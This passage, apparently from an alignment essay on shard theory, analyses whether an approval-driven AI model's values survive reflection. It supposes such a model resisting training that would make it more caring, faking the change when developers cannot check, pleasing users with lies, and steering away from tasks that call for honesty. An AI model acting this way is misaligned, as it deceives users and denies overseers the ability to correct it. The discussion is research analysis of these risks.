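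If the friendship argument shows that good values survive reflection, it shows that proxies do too. Suppose an approval-driven model considers training that would make it care about people even when they disapprove. It predicts that it would then tell them more unwelcome truths and receive less approval. Its approval-shard therefore pushes against the training, just as the diamond-shard pushes against losing its interest in diamonds.

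A shard's resistance to self-deception doesn't protect other people from being deceived either. The approval-shard would reject a daydream in which everyone was pleased, but a successful lie really does please people, so it satisfies the shard without any self-deception.

Valuing approval differs from valuing diamonds because the people who give approval have opinions about what an AI should value. If a model's developers want it to become more caring and can tell whether it has, the approval it would gain from them by changing may outweigh the approval it would lose from users. A model driven by approval might then accept the training sincerely, because changing would get it more of what it already values. If the developers can't tell, pretending to have changed would earn their approval and keep its users happy as well.

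Pope said on AXRP that most people would accept a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but that they want to remain good people. He thinks people learn which traits to endorse partly from others' reactions and partly by applying their own preferences to themselves. In an approval-driven model, both processes could favour care if people noticed and valued it. Where people couldn't notice care, the model's own preferences would still favour approval.

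### Whether more thought improves values

One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* asked how Turner would distinguish searching for a plan that fools one's values from thinking longer and considering more options. Someone who wants to help people might predict that more thought would lead them to waste their life on philosophy, and so refuse to think further. The same reluctance that protects a value from corruption could also keep it from improving.

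Turner answered that if the person really expected to waste their life and went ahead anyway, they made a mistake by their own standards. He also described how reflection might broaden a value. Someone might start by helping only neighbours and friends. Their shards for empathy, fairness, cooperation and local helping could then jointly support a concern for people far away. On this account, reflection can use existing values to create one that no single shard had before.

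Udell's view of moral philosophy suggests a further limit. He thinks people look for a rule that satisfies each of their shards in the situations that shard covers. Outside those situations, nothing determines what the rule requires. An approval-driven model that also cares a little about people might consider the rules "do what people will thank you for" and "do what is good for people". Both fit the ordinary conversations in which the shards agree. Choosing between the rules requires a case where they conflict, and in that case each shard would favour a different one.

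It is also unclear how simple shards become capable of any of this. The same commenter said that the theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that plan and negotiate, leaving a "big hole in the middle". Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. Lang recognised the values handshake in people who try to satisfy different parts of themselves, but thought the idea was far ahead of the evidence about AI. Chan noted that the theory doesn't specify how shards' bids combine into an action, and without that nobody can calculate what a weak shard would get from a bargain.

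Some readers doubt that several shards would survive long enough to bargain. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), one contributor argued that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but that greater intelligence and reflection would by default turn them into maximisers or make them pursue reward. Lang had suggested a milder version, in which an agent that plans well unlearns its older habits and keeps only a few goals, so small differences between those goals have large effects. An approval-driven model could then lose the minor influences that had made it kind in ordinary conversations.

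Timing would then matter a lot. Steiner worried that a system that reflects too early would lock in crude goals, while one that reflects too late might already have learned to exploit its reward. Turner wasn't convinced that there is a single safe period between the two. Another commenter said that people reflect and still change their moral views, so a reflective system's values don't have to be locked in. Steiner replied that this may be true of people but not of AI systems.

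### When a weaker shard could gain ground

An intended shard can outweigh a stronger one when its own concept is strongly active and the other shard's concept is only weakly active. After ten rewarded actions, the two-concept policy helped only 22% of the time when helping brought strong disapproval. If the person would be only mildly annoyed, putting the approval concept at −0.3 instead of −1.0, the total would be 0.84 − (0.3 × 2.09), or about 0.21, and the policy would help about 55% of the time.

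Reflection would preserve this advantage if shards bargained roughly in proportion to their strength. Turner told Wentworth that he expects something like this, except that shards below a certain strength might have no effect on the final values. The care-shard would also need to play a part in planning. Udell expects that shards which plan will work around those that are little more than reflexes, so a habit of saying kind things might have no influence on a decision about retraining.

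A weaker shard could also gain by acting before the stronger one becomes active. Udell describes a person whose drinking-shard takes over once they see a drink, so their other shards keep it in check by staying away from bars. A model's concern for its users might likewise have the most influence before a conversation starts. With no particular user to please yet, the model could arrange for a second model to check its medical advice, or ask not to see users' ratings.

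The stronger shard can use the same tactic. Chan pointed out that shards that plan can steer an agent away from situations that activate their rivals, depriving those rivals of further rewards. A chatbot has little opportunity for this because users choose the questions, but an agent that chooses its own tasks could avoid those that call for unwelcome honesty. Developers can counteract this by choosing some tasks themselves and rewarding help that people didn't want at the time, provided the developers can tell it helped.

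The approval concept might also change as the model learns more. "The user approves" could mean that they are pleased now, or that they would be pleased if they knew everything the model knows. Someone who prefers the second kind of approval will tell a friend about a serious mistake, even when the friend would never have found out. A model that refined its concept toward the second meaning would come much closer to caring about people. But if its rewards came from what users said at the time, training would have strengthened the first meaning more often, and by Turner's reasoning a shard tied to that meaning would steer the model away from the change.

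A model that uses its understanding of human values only to predict approval can't take any of these routes. It has no weaker care-shard to strengthen, and nothing in it would detect that care is missing. More reflection would make it better at predicting what people want to hear. Any care would have to come from further training or direct changes to the model.
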